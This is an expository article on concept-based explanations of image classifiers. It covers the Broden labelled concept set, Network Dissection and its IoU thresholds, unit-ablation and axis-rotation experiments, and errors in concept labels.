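# Concept-based explanation of image classifiers: human-labelled concept sets such as Broden and the concepts found in the network itself

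## What a concept-based explanation claims

Concept-based explanation methods describe what a trained image classifier does in terms of concepts such as "bed", "striped" or "pointy ears". An image classifier takes a picture and returns a category. Those discussed here are mostly convolutional neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned during training. Many other explanation methods weight each pixel by its influence on the answer. Concept-based methods instead search the network's internal numbers for something that corresponds to a thing or property a person could point at.

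A classifier can be accurate for bad reasons. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, cites a well-known case in which a network could tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that included the concept "snow" would have exposed the problem.

### From pixels to "bedroom"

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 scene categories, such as "bedroom". The network has the widely used VGG-16 design and was trained on about 1.8 million photographs. It picks the right category for 53.3% of photographs that were not in its training data, compared with 0.27% for random guessing.

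The photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers and passes through a sequence of layers, thirteen of them convolutional in VGG-16. Each convolutional layer contains many units, and each unit has a small window of weights that slides across the output of the previous layer. At every position, the unit multiplies the numbers under the window by its weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The resulting grid, called the unit's activation map, shows how strongly the unit responds at each place in the image. Units in the early layers tend to respond to edges. Units in later layers combine the maps from the previous layer, so each of their responses depends on a larger part of the image.

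VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 units, each of which produces a 14 by 14 map of activations. One can read the layer's output as 512 maps or as 196 positions with 512 activations each. The 512 activations at a position are the coordinates of a point in the layer's feature space, so each position in the image corresponds to one point.

The network still has to turn these maps into one score per category. VGG-16 does so with three more layers of a different type, which make the last steps hard to follow. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) replaced such layers with something simpler, at a cost of one or two percentage points of accuracy in most of the networks they tried. Their version averages each activation map of the last convolutional layer into a single number. The averages F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on form the feature vector,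 and the score for a class is a weighted sum of its entries:

S(bedroom) = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ

Each weight w connects one unit to one class. A final step, the softmax, turns the class scores into probabilities.

Suppose, for example, that one unit responds to beds, with an average activation of 2.0 and a weight of 1.5 for "bedroom". A lamp unit averages 1.0 with a weight of 0.8, and a stove unit averages 0.5 with a weight of −1.2. The bedroom score is then 3.0 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 3.2. The network itself has only numbered units and weights, so calling one of those units a bed unit is itself a claim that needs evidence.

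### Where the network looked, and what it found there

The weighted sum also yields a heatmap, a picture of which regions contributed to the score. Write fₖ(x, y) for the activation of unit k at position (x, y). Since each F is a total over positions (up to a constant that the weights can absorb), the order of the two sums does not matter, and the class score equals the total over all positions of

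M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + … + wₙfₙ(x, y)

M, enlarged to the size of the photograph, shows how much each place added to the "bedroom" score. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues called it a class activation map. It is exact for networks of this form, but it adds all the units together at every position, so it doesn't show which units responded. A bright patch over the bed could come from a unit that responds to beds, to pillows, or to any pale rumpled cloth.

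*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that estimates people's ages. The heatmaps for three faces all highlight the eyes. The network put one face in the 3–7 group because of large irides and round eyes, another in the 25–32 group because more of the white of the eye was visible and the eyebrows stood out more, and the last in the over-60 group because of wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs. For a woodpecker that the network identified as a Northern Flicker, the heatmap highlighted the head. When Achtibat and colleagues separated the contributions of individual units, the largest came from a dotted texture, which they located mainly on the bird's body. They chose the names "dots" and "red spot" by interpreting example images, so the account of what the network responded to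 rests partly on human judgement.

*Visual-TCAV* (2024) describes a network that misclassified a photograph of an ox as a dalmatian. The concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. A developer can learn considerably more from this than from a heat map that highlights the animal's flank.

Some evidence suggests that people notice the difference. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reports an experiment with images that each showed an object above a written caption. One model relied on the object and another on the caption, and fifty people had to tell the two apart. With heatmaps only 52% answered correctly, which is about chance. With scores for the concepts "image" and "caption" they were almost always right. The experiment somewhat favours the concept method, because the experimenters knew the two possible answers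 beforehand and supplied exactly those as concepts, whereas in practice nobody supplies the right candidates.

Heatmaps and concepts can also be used together. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) splits a class activation map into several heatmaps, one per concept, plus one for whatever is left over. As Schwalbe (2022) points out in the review *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a heatmap describes one image, whereas the association between a concept and a part of the network is meant to hold for every image.

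### Representation, dependence, completeness

"Bedroom, because of the bed" sounds like a single statement, but it can carry three claims of increasing ambition.

The weakest claim is representation, meaning that something in the network's activations goes along with the presence of beds. To check it, one runs images with labelled beds through the network and sees whether some unit, or some combination of units, responds where the beds are. Networks do develop such responses without being trained to. Bau and colleagues found a unit in their scene classifier that locates airplanes, although no training label was "airplane". Used on its own to pick out airplanes in a different image collection, the unit reached 85.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Freiesleben's definition of representation is stricter. It requires that a part of the model coactivate with instances of the concept, and also that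 removing or manipulating that part change the role the concept plays in the prediction. Keeping these two conditions apart is clearer, because the first can hold without the second.

Dependence is the claim that the output would change if the concept did. Yeh and colleagues describe a precise measure of this, the causal concept effect, which is the average output when the concept is forced to be present in the images minus the average output when it is forced to be absent. The toy sum above shows how a network can represent a concept without a given output depending on it. If the bed unit's weight for "bedroom" is set to zero, the unit still responds to beds, perhaps because beds help with "hospital room", but the bedroom score no longer depends on the unit.

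Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real networks. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues that removing the unit that supposedly represents wings in a bird classifier changes its predictions marginally or not at all. Freiesleben reviews the published removal experiments on image classifiers and puts the average loss of accuracy on a class at around 8%, with one extreme case of 50%. By contrast, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) finds that the more selectively a unit responds to particular classes, the more its removal tends to reduce accuracy on specific classes.

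Bau and colleagues switched off the four units that mattered most for "ski resort", and the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Those four units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off the top twenty units lowered the ski resort accuracy to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while accuracy over all 365 categories fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

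These results conflict less than they seem to. Removing one unit is a much weaker intervention than removing twenty, and a loss confined to one class nearly disappears when averaged over hundreds of classes. Bau and colleagues also chose the units by how much damage removing them did, and looked up the matching concepts afterwards. Their results are good evidence that some units with recognisable concepts matter a great deal to some classes. But a unit that matches beds doesn't necessarily affect the bedroom score, so each such link has to be tested separately.

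An attack on the same network gives a further hint about "bedroom". An algorithm altered a ski-resort photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the network then classified it as a bedroom. Among the units most important to "bedroom", those that matched beds, people's heads and sofas became more active in places where the picture shows none of these. Bedroom photographs may well have people in them, though most people would not list heads as evidence for a bedroom.

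Such correlations can also make a test for dependence misleading. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that separates cats from dogs by colour alone, trained on data where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. A method that measures association may well link the output to "cat", because "cat" and "white" nearly coincide in the activations. Beds and pillows would pose the same problem for the scene classifier.

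Completeness, the claim that the listed concepts together account for the output, is the most demanding of the three. It can fail even when dependence holds for every concept on the list. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues broke down one prediction of "living room", "wall" contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%, with smaller amounts from other labelled concepts. The remaining 40.2% came from none of the labelled concepts. An explanation of "bedroom" as bed, lamp and pillow could be right about all three and still leave out as much of the score.

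Yeh and colleagues measure completeness by taking the accuracy of classifying images from the concept scores alone, subtracting the accuracy of guessing, and dividing by the network's own accuracy, also less guessing. If concept scores allowed 30% accuracy for the scene classifier, completeness would be (30 − 0.27) / (53.3 − 0.27), or about 0.56. They also give an extreme example, a model that receives independent on-off features and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on. Flipping any one feature flips the output, so the output depends on every feature. A list of all the features has a completeness of 1, but omitting a single feature reduces it to 0, because the rest give no clue whether the total is odd or even. Scene classifiers are unlikely to behave this way, but the example shows that completeness cannot be inferred from any number of successful tests on individual concepts.

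A high completeness score does not prove dependence either. Yeh and colleagues note that even a random direction in feature space carries some information about the class, so a list of concepts can predict the output even if the network does not use them. This is one reason to run separate tests. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), for example, scores its explanations both by how much performance returns as the top concepts are added back (sufficiency) and by how much is lost as they are removed (necessity).

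### Two starting points

All of this assumes a list of concepts to test, which can come from people or from the network.

A human-centred explanation starts from a concept set that people choose in advance, with labelled example images for each concept. The method then searches the network's activations for the best match for each concept. The best-known concept set is Broden, which *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used to label the units of image classifiers. A model-centred explanation extracts recurring patterns from the network's activations without using concept labels, for instance by grouping pieces of images that produce similar activations. A person may name the patterns afterwards.

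The definitions differ in where the candidate concepts come from, which determines what each method can miss. A human-centred method cannot report a concept that is missing from its list. If the scene classifier recognises bedrooms partly by a pattern in how light falls through curtains, and the list has "curtain" but nothing for the light, the explanation will attribute the light's effect to the curtain or leave it unexplained. A model-centred method could in principle return the light pattern itself, but someone would then have to work out what it is.

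Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard, a pattern that a model-centred method finds in the activations may still be an ordinary human concept, such as "bed".

Usage varies. Yeh and colleagues use "human-centered" to describe the audience of an explanation, so they apply it to concept explanations in general, including those whose concepts an algorithm discovered, in contrast to pixel-level explanations. Schwalbe separates methods that start from human-labelled concepts from those that find concepts in the network, but calls them supervised and unsupervised. Schwalbe reserves "semantic concept" for something that natural language can describe, so a nameless pattern doesn't qualify until someone can describe it in words.

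For the same bedroom classifier, a human-labelled concept set such as Broden gives a list of named concepts, while searching the network itself gives a list of patterns that still need interpreting. The two methods may or may not find the same concepts.

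## Broden and other human-labelled concept sets

To find out whether the bedroom classifier has a unit for beds, a researcher needs photographs in which someone has marked the beds. The same goes for pillows, wood, stripes and anything else a unit might respond to. Bau and colleagues needed labels for everything from colours to whole scenes, and no existing collection had them all. So in 2017 they merged five collections into one and named it Broden, for "broadly and densely labelled dataset".

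Each collection supplies different labels. ADE (also called ADE20K) has scenes, objects and parts of objects. Pascal-Context adds more objects, and Pascal-Part adds more parts, such as cats' legs. The materials come from OpenSurfaces and the textures from the Describable Textures Dataset. Annotators marked the exact pixels of objects, parts and materials, while a scene or texture label applies to the whole picture. A program labelled the colours, giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names based on earlier research on how people name colours.

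Schwalbe counts 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts in the result. They fall into six categories:

| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 | street |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | flower |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | headboard |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | metal |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | swirly |
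| Colour | 11 | assigned by a program | 59,250 | pink |

The rows add up to 1,376 concepts, 179 more than the total that Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) give for the same table in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They do not explain the gap, but the rows may count a word twice if it belongs to two categories, while the total counts it once. "Door" would be such a word if it were both an object in a room and a part of a car.

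Broden has far more examples of some concepts than others, with an average of 38 photographs per scene concept and 1,703 per material concept. The average colour name occurs in about 94% of all the images, so knowing that a photograph contains a particular colour usually reveals almost nothing else about it. Colour labels are useful only because they mark exact pixels.

### How the merging works

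Broden combines five collections that were made for different purposes and in which the same things often have different names, so Bau and colleagues needed rules for merging them.

The basic rule is that every concept must correspond to an English word. Labels that share a synonym become one concept. Merging them removes duplicates, but also any difference in what the original annotators meant by those labels.

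Position does not count. Qualifiers such as "left" and "top" disappear, and labels that differ only in these become the same concept.

Merging labels by synonym can go too far, because some synonyms are very broad. If "machine" counted as a synonym for "car", for example, cars might be merged with other things that people call machines. Bau and colleagues therefore listed 29 over-general synonyms for the merging to ignore. This rule prevents unsuitable merges without removing any images or concepts.

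Finally, a label needs at least 10 images. This removes the rarest concepts, but ten images are few for a set meant to show what a concept looks like in general.

Bau and colleagues illustrate the rules with a single black pixel from Pascal-Part labelled "left front cat leg". The rules drop "left" and "front" because they only describe position. They merge "cat" with the cat labels from the other collections and make "leg" part of a general "leg" concept. The program that assigns colours adds "black", so the pixel ends up with the labels "cat", "leg" and "black", all valid at once.

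The merging removes any connection between the three labels, as well as the position of the leg. One could work out from the overlap that the leg belongs to the cat, but "cat leg" is not a concept on the list. This can affect which units get a label. Network Dissection, the method for which Bau and colleagues built Broden, compares the region where a unit responds most strongly with each labelled region, and it gives the unit a label only if the overlap exceeds 4% of their combined area. Suppose that cat legs make up a tenth of all the leg pixels in Broden. A unit that perfectly picked out cat legs would overlap with "leg" by 10% and so count as a leg unit. A unit that perfectly picked out only left front cat legs would overlap with "leg" by about 2.5%. It would probably get no label at all, because a single leg also covers little of a cat.

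Bau and colleagues published the script that downloads and merges the collections, so anyone can inspect or change the rules. For example, someone studying a network that recognises animals might well want to restore the label "front leg".

### What a labelled list leaves out

To be in Broden, a concept needs a word for it, a region (which may be the whole picture) and a yes-or-no answer to whether it is present. "Bed" meets these requirements easily, but much of what a network could respond to does not.

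Orientation is the clearest case, since the merging removes it on purpose. Bau and colleagues examined a scene classifier with five convolutional layers and found a unit in the fourth layer whose best match in Broden was "crosswalk", though people who had looked at the unit's images described it as "horizontal lines". Broden has a "striped" texture but no concept for the direction of the stripes, so "crosswalk" was the closest match available. Someone who read only the label might conclude that the network detects crosswalks. Some disagreements have other causes. Zhou and colleagues mention another unit in that layer that matched "chequered", while people described it as "windows". Both descriptions may be right, since a wall of windows is chequered.

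Broden's vocabulary describes the units in some layers better than in others. Bau and colleagues showed people fifteen images for each unit, with the areas of strongest response highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. They included only units that people could describe. In the first layer, people accepted 37% of the labels taken from Broden and 82% of the descriptions written by other people. In the fifth layer, they accepted 71% and 91%. The way the method matches units to labels could explain some of the difference, but Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to the vocabulary, since Broden's colours and textures describe only a minority of the units there well.

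Broden also lacks relations between objects. It can record that a picture contains a bed and a window, but not that the bed is under the window. Combinations of properties on one surface can also be hard to label. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *CoProNN*, asked an entomologist which visual concepts would help a layperson tell apart five easily confused species of wild bee. The concepts were "fuzzy orange", "fuzzy yellow with black stripes" and "smooth shiny dark brown". None of these is a single word, so a list built like Broden could only approximate "fuzzy orange" with separate labels for the texture and the colour.

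A texture label either applies to a picture or does not, so a cloth with faint stripes gets the same "striped" label as a zebra. Labelled sets could record degrees instead. Schwalbe lists methods that use concepts with continuous values, and suggests that "weather" could have separate values for raininess and cloudiness. People would presumably find it harder to assign these values than to answer yes or no.

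A human-labelled concept set cannot include a pattern that people have no word for. In Bau and colleagues' results, a unit that responds to something missing from Broden looks the same as one that responds to nothing recognisable.

Another weakness of the yes-or-no format is that a missing label does not always mean "no". Only the texture collection has texture labels, so striped wallpaper in a bedroom photograph from ADE has no "striped" label. Bau and colleagues get round this by scoring each concept only on images that have some label from the same category. That works for textures but not entirely for materials, because OpenSurfaces annotators sometimes marked one region and left others blank. If a unit responds to an unmarked patch of metal in a picture where only wood is marked, its correct response counts as a mistake.

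### Errors in the labels

So far the problem has been what the words leave out. The images behind the words can also be unsuitable.

Chiaburu and colleagues wanted to explain a classifier of five animals (cheetah, garter snake, tiger, mud turtle and zebra) using Broden's "striped", "dotted" and "chequered". They found that the striped images showed animal stripes, such as those of tigers and fish, while the dotted and chequered ones showed clothing or materials, or came from drawing software. Every label may be correct, but the striped images also share fur and scales, and the dotted ones share cloth, so a method that learns "striped" from these images could partly be learning "animal". A high score for "striped" on the tiger class would then be hard to interpret. Chiaburu and colleagues examined three textures while promoting their own alternative to Broden, so this doesn't show how common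 the problem is. Anyone who uses a texture from Broden can easily check for it by looking at the images first.

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, a preprint from October, report wrong labels in an image set partly adapted from Broden. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) put the set together in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* to explain why classifiers make mistakes. It has 170 concepts, many of them adapted from Broden, and also covers image qualities such as blurriness. Each concept typically has 100 images that show it and 100 that don't. The set later circulated with the code for another method, and Tokas and colleagues describe it as a repackaged version of Broden made of image crops.

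After getting inconsistent results, Tokas and colleagues used SigLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, to turn the name of each concept into a vector. They then tested whether this vector could separate the pictures labelled with the concept from the rest. When they looked at the pictures for the concepts with the worst scores, they found that the labels were wrong, although they had expected to find concepts that SigLIP failed to represent. They judged 27 of the 170 concepts (16%) mislabelled and dropped them, including "eyebrow", "faucet", "beak", "clock", "knob" and the scene "bedroom".

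The errors may come from the cropping rather than from the original Broden. Most of the 27 concepts are small objects or parts of objects, and a crop from a larger photograph can easily miss an eyebrow or a knob. A crop of a bedroom may not look like a bedroom. Tokas and colleagues did not test the original images, so their result does not give an error rate for Broden's 1,197 concepts. For the repackaged set, 27 could be too low, because they inspected only the concepts with the worst scores.

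The set had already been through a quality check. Abid and colleagues trained a small classifier for each concept and tested it on held-out images, and 168 of the 170 reached the required accuracy of 70%. If the images stayed the same afterwards, at least 25 of the 27 mislabelled concepts must have passed. The check could miss these errors because it measures whether the images with a label differ consistently from the others, not whether the label is the right word for the difference. A hundred pictures of taps labelled "clock" would pass easily. The check by Tokas and colleagues could catch such an error because it started from the word.

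### Broden+ and more specialised sets

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding*, wanted to train a network to label as many concepts as possible in a photograph, but Broden's classes were too unbalanced for that. Their revised version, Broden+, keeps an object only if it appears in at least 50 images and covers at least 50,000 pixels in total. Parts must appear in at least 20 images and materials in at least 50. The team also merged similar concepts by hand, so that "stone" and "concrete" became "stone", and removed all colours, along with objects and parts that were conceptually inconsistent.

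Broden+ has 57,095 images, not many fewer than the original, but its stricter limits reduce the number of objects from 584 to 335 and parts from 234 to 152. The remaining concepts are better supported. Schwalbe gives a total of 1,002 concepts, but this apparently counts 77 objects twice, because Xiao and colleagues list the objects that have labelled parts in a separate row. Without the repeats there are 925.

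Xiao and colleagues also replaced more than 400 scene names with the 365 categories of the Places dataset, which are the categories the bedroom classifier predicts. Anyone using Broden+ to explain that classifier would have to leave the scenes out, because otherwise the explanation could be circular, with the concept "bedroom" explaining why the network predicts "bedroom".

Researchers can also use one of Broden's source datasets alone. ADE20K accounts for 22,210 of the images in Broden+, and the two Pascal collections together for 10,103. Both sources are fully annotated, with an "unlabelled" class for regions outside the categories, so a missing "bed" label is better evidence that there is no bed than it would be in a partly annotated set. Neither source gives Broden texture or material labels, and the Pascal collections give it no scene labels. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues found in *Overlooked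 Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022) that different sets can lead to very different explanations.

Other labelled sets cover a single subject. CelebA, for example, has about 200,000 portraits of celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "bald". The Caltech-UCSD Birds set, usually called CUB-200-2011, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species of bird. According to Schwalbe, it gives the locations of 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as the colour of the wing or the shape of the beak. Researchers have used it to train concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict labelled concepts and then use them to predict the class.

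CUB's attributes can tie a colour to a part, such as a wing, whereas Broden's merging discards this connection and labels the cat's leg separately as "black" and "leg". CUB also records whether an attribute is visible, which helps to distinguish a bird without a red wing from a bird whose wing is out of sight. But it marks the locations of parts and not their outlines, so it cannot be used to measure how well a unit's response covers a wing. All 312 attributes describe birds, so they are no use for other images, such as those of bedrooms.

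## Units matched to labelled concepts: Network Dissection

To find a unit that detects beds, Network Dissection measures how well each unit's activation map matches the areas occupied by beds in a set of photographs. It repeats this for pillows, wood, stripes and the rest of Broden's list, making 1,197 comparisons for every unit. The method needs no extra training because Bau and colleagues only run Broden's images through the trained network and record how each unit responds.

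### From an activation map to a label

The procedure for one unit has six steps.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and store the unit's activation map for each.
2. Pool the activations from all positions in all images, and find the value T that only 0.5% of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image's labels. The maps are coarse (14 by 14 positions in the last layer of VGG-16), so the pixels in between take blends of the neighbouring values.
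4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T. These pixels are the unit's mask, and everything else counts as no response.
5. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the mask and the labelled region divided by the number in at least one of them. Both counts run over all the images together.
6. Take the concept with the highest IoU. If the score exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

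Every unit gets its own T, so a unit with generally large activations doesn't get a larger mask than the others. If a unit passes 0.04 for several concepts, it keeps only the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 2,000,000 pixels, the labelled beds cover 3,000,000, and the two overlap in 400,000. Their union is 2,000,000 + 3,000,000 − 400,000 = 4,600,000 pixels, so the IoU is 400,000 / 4,600,000, or 0.087. This is more than twice the threshold, so the unit counts as a bed detector.

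The score is far above chance. A mask that covered 0.5% of all pixels at random would catch about 0.5% of the bed pixels, or 15,000, for an IoU of about 0.003. But 80% of this unit's mask lies outside the beds and 87% of the bed pixels lie outside the mask, so the phrase "bed detector" suggests a much closer match than the unit achieves.

### What the thresholds rule out

Fixing the mask at 0.5% of positions also limits which concepts can ever get a detector. The best possible case is that the smaller of the two regions lies entirely inside the larger, and the IoU is then the smaller area divided by the larger. For a concept that covers a share c of all pixels, the highest possible score is

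- 0.005 / c if c is more than 0.5%, which exceeds 0.04 only if c is below 12.5%;
- c / 0.005 if c is less than 0.5%, which exceeds 0.04 only if c is above 0.02%.

A concept that covers less than 0.02% or more than 12.5% of pixels can't have a detector, however faithfully a unit follows it. Bau and colleagues do not give this calculation. It is only approximate, because they score each concept on the images that have labels from the same category, and a unit's mask may cover more or less than 0.5% of the pixels in those images.

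The upper limit matters mainly for colours. Each pixel in Broden is labelled with one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of pixels, and a unit can score at most about 0.055 for it. No unit can score high enough to match a colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels.

The lower limit affects rare objects. Going by the counts for Broden+, roughly 32,000 images have object labels, and 0.5% of their pixels equals 160 whole images. If an object appears in ten photographs, the minimum for inclusion in Broden, and fills a tenth of each, its pixels add up to one whole image. A unit that responded most strongly to exactly this object would still get a mask 160 times as large, filled out with the regions of next-highest activation, and its IoU would be about 0.006. So Broden contains concepts for which the method could hardly ever find a detector.

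Zhou and colleagues tried masks covering from 0.25% to 4% of positions. Very small masks miss some objects, while large ones give more units generic labels such as colours and textures. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but both matched "brown" with a larger mask. Zhou and colleagues prefer small masks because they bring out what is specific about each unit. The arithmetic above probably also contributes to the change in labels, because a small mask puts a common colour at a disadvantage whatever the unit does. "Horse" describes only the second unit's strongest responses. Later layers also receive its weaker responses, for which "brown" may be the better description.

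The cut-off of 0.04 is less of a worry. Bau and colleagues report that changing it alters how many detectors each network has, but not how the networks rank. A count such as "this layer has 50 detectors" therefore means little unless the cut-off is given, though comparing layers is safer.

### Are single units the right thing to label?

A layer with 256 units describes each position in an image with 256 numbers, the coordinates of a point in feature space. Rotating the axes of that space gives 256 different numbers, each a weighted sum of the old ones, and loses no information because the rotation can be reversed. If the rotated axes matched labelled concepts as often as the units do, there would be no good reason to study units in particular. Szegedy and colleagues claimed in 2013 that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units.

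Bau and colleagues tested this on the fifth and last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early, fairly simple network, trained on photographs of 205 kinds of scene. They applied a random rotation to the layer's 256 coordinates and dissected the result as if each new axis were a unit. The number of unique detectors, which counts each matched concept once, fell by 80%. Smaller rotations in the same direction caused smaller drops.

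The rotated layer is as useful for classification as the original, since the next layer could begin by undoing the rotation. Zhou and colleagues tested this by freezing the lower part of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy and retraining its top layers from scratch, once on the normal activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy reached 51.9% and 51.7%, respectively. How well a layer's units match human labels is therefore separate from how well the network performs.

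The conclusion that units are special holds less widely than it seemed to in 2017. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the rotation test on three networks trained to classify objects. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation again reduced the number of interpretable units. When they trained a ResNet-50 without the ReLU, the step that replaces negative values with zero, at the output of each block of layers, rotation no longer reduced the number. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks this final ReLU, rotation increased it.

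Their explanation is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the units' own axes special. Take a layer with two units and the points (1, −1) and (1, 0). The ReLU turns both into (1, 0), and no later layer can separate them. If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the points become (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so they stay distinct. The only changes of axes that avoid this problem are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. Without a ReLU, there is no comparable reason for concepts to line up with units.

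Godfrey and colleagues add that the two networks without the final ReLU had far fewer interpretable units to begin with, so their results are based on small counts. Still, anyone labelling a network's units should first check what kind of layer they come from.

### Which networks have the most detectors

Because every network is tested against the same list of concepts, Bau and colleagues could compare networks by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. In their 2017 comparison, ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later placed DenseNet second. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Bau and colleagues suggest this is because scenes are made up of many objects, so recognising objects helps a network classify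 scenes.

Both rankings need some care because a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept, which Zhou and colleagues list as a bias of the measure. When Bau and colleagues simplified the end of AlexNet and increased the units in its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768, the number of unique detectors rose considerably, although accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Increasing the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more. Relative to the number of units, VGG ranked above ResNet.

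The advantage of scene networks may also be partly due to Broden, because its scenes and many of its objects come from ADE, a collection of scenes. ImageNet's categories include many dog breeds, but units that distinguished breeds would at best all match Broden's "dog" and would count as one unique detector.

Other comparisons are easier to trust because their results make sense independently of the method. Bau and colleagues dissected several networks trained without human labels on tasks such as putting the pieces of a picture back in order. These networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One, trained to add colour to grey images, had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect, since its input was always grey.

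Batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet but hardly affected its accuracy, which rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns.

### The 2020 study

Bau and colleagues changed the method in 2020 for their study of the VGG-16 scene classifier. The mask covered the top 1% of activations instead of 0.5%, which by the same rough arithmetic moves the limits to 0.04% and 25% of pixels. A second network, trained by Xiao and colleagues to label the pixels of a photograph, replaced the human labellers and marked the concepts in images from the scene classifier's validation set.

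This makes it possible to dissect a network on the kind of images it was built for without annotating them by hand. It also allows a longer list of concepts, 1,825 in all. Bau and colleagues cut each object into top, bottom, left and right halves and treated the halves as parts, which partly restores the information about position that was lost in Broden's merging.

The drawback is that the labelling network makes mistakes. Its average IoU against human annotations is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit's score for "bed" therefore measures its agreement with another network's predictions of where the beds are. The labelling errors would usually lower the score of a unit that really detects beds, but they could raise a score if the two networks confuse the same things.

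The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several units often matched the same concept. The airplane unit, which reached 85.6% accuracy on a different image collection, had an IoU of 9.0%, about the same as the bed unit in the worked example. The scene categories include "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", but photographs of these do not always show an airplane, so the network must have learned to pick out airplanes because that helps it classify the scenes.

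An accuracy of 85.6% on a balanced test is good evidence that the unit has to do with airplanes, but the unit would be a poor detector in the everyday sense. Suppose it's right 85.6% of the time both for photographs with airplanes and for those without, and one photograph in a hundred shows an airplane. Among 1,000 photographs, it would find about 9 of the 10 airplanes and wrongly flag about 143 photographs without one.

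### Removing units

The 2020 study also tested whether the units affect the classifier's predictions. Bau and colleagues removed a unit by setting its output to zero, without retraining the network. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on the training images, then removed groups of units and measured the effect on held-out images.

For "ski resort", removing the twenty most important units brought accuracy close to chance, as described earlier. When Bau and colleagues instead kept those twenty and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts fell only from 81.4% to 77.7%. Accuracy over all 365 categories fell to 2.1%, because the other classes had lost the units they needed. Averaged over the 365 classes, removing a class's top twenty units left an accuracy of 53.0%, where guessing gives 50%, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by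 3.6 percentage points.

These results partly settle a dispute over whether interpreting single units is misleading. An earlier study had suggested that it could be, because units that respond very selectively to one class may even harm a network's performance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* describes a unit whose removal lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, though some classes lost more accuracy than others.

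But the removal experiments don't test the labels, since shuffling the names "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree" among the units would not change the results. Separately, units important to many classes tend to have a higher IoU with their best concept than units important to one class or none. This correlation across the layer links importance to the labels, but it doesn't show whether any particular unit has the right name.

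### From "best match" to "this unit detects X"

Network Dissection always finds a best match for a unit, because some concept on the list must have the highest IoU. An IoU above 0.04 rules out chance, as the worked example shows, but the unit may still respond to something else that often appears where the concept does.

Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will not score well if its concept is missing from Broden. Zhou and colleagues give the examples of "the corner of a room", which is hard to name in a single word, and a leg of a wooden stool, which is more specific than anything on the list. The method would miss a unit for either concept, even though a person could describe it. A missing concept can also lead to a misleading label, as when a "horizontal lines" unit was labelled "crosswalk".

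The human ratings mentioned earlier give a rough idea of how often labels mislead, and Zhou and colleagues break them down by type of concept. For object units in AlexNet's fifth layer, raters accepted 75% of the method's labels and 90% of the descriptions written by people. For texture units, they accepted 39% and 96%. There were only 23 texture units, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is large enough that a label such as "chequered" or "striped" in a late layer warrants more doubt than "bed".

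Even 75% may overstate how well the method works, because raters saw only the fifteen images chosen for each unit, not how the unit responded to other images.

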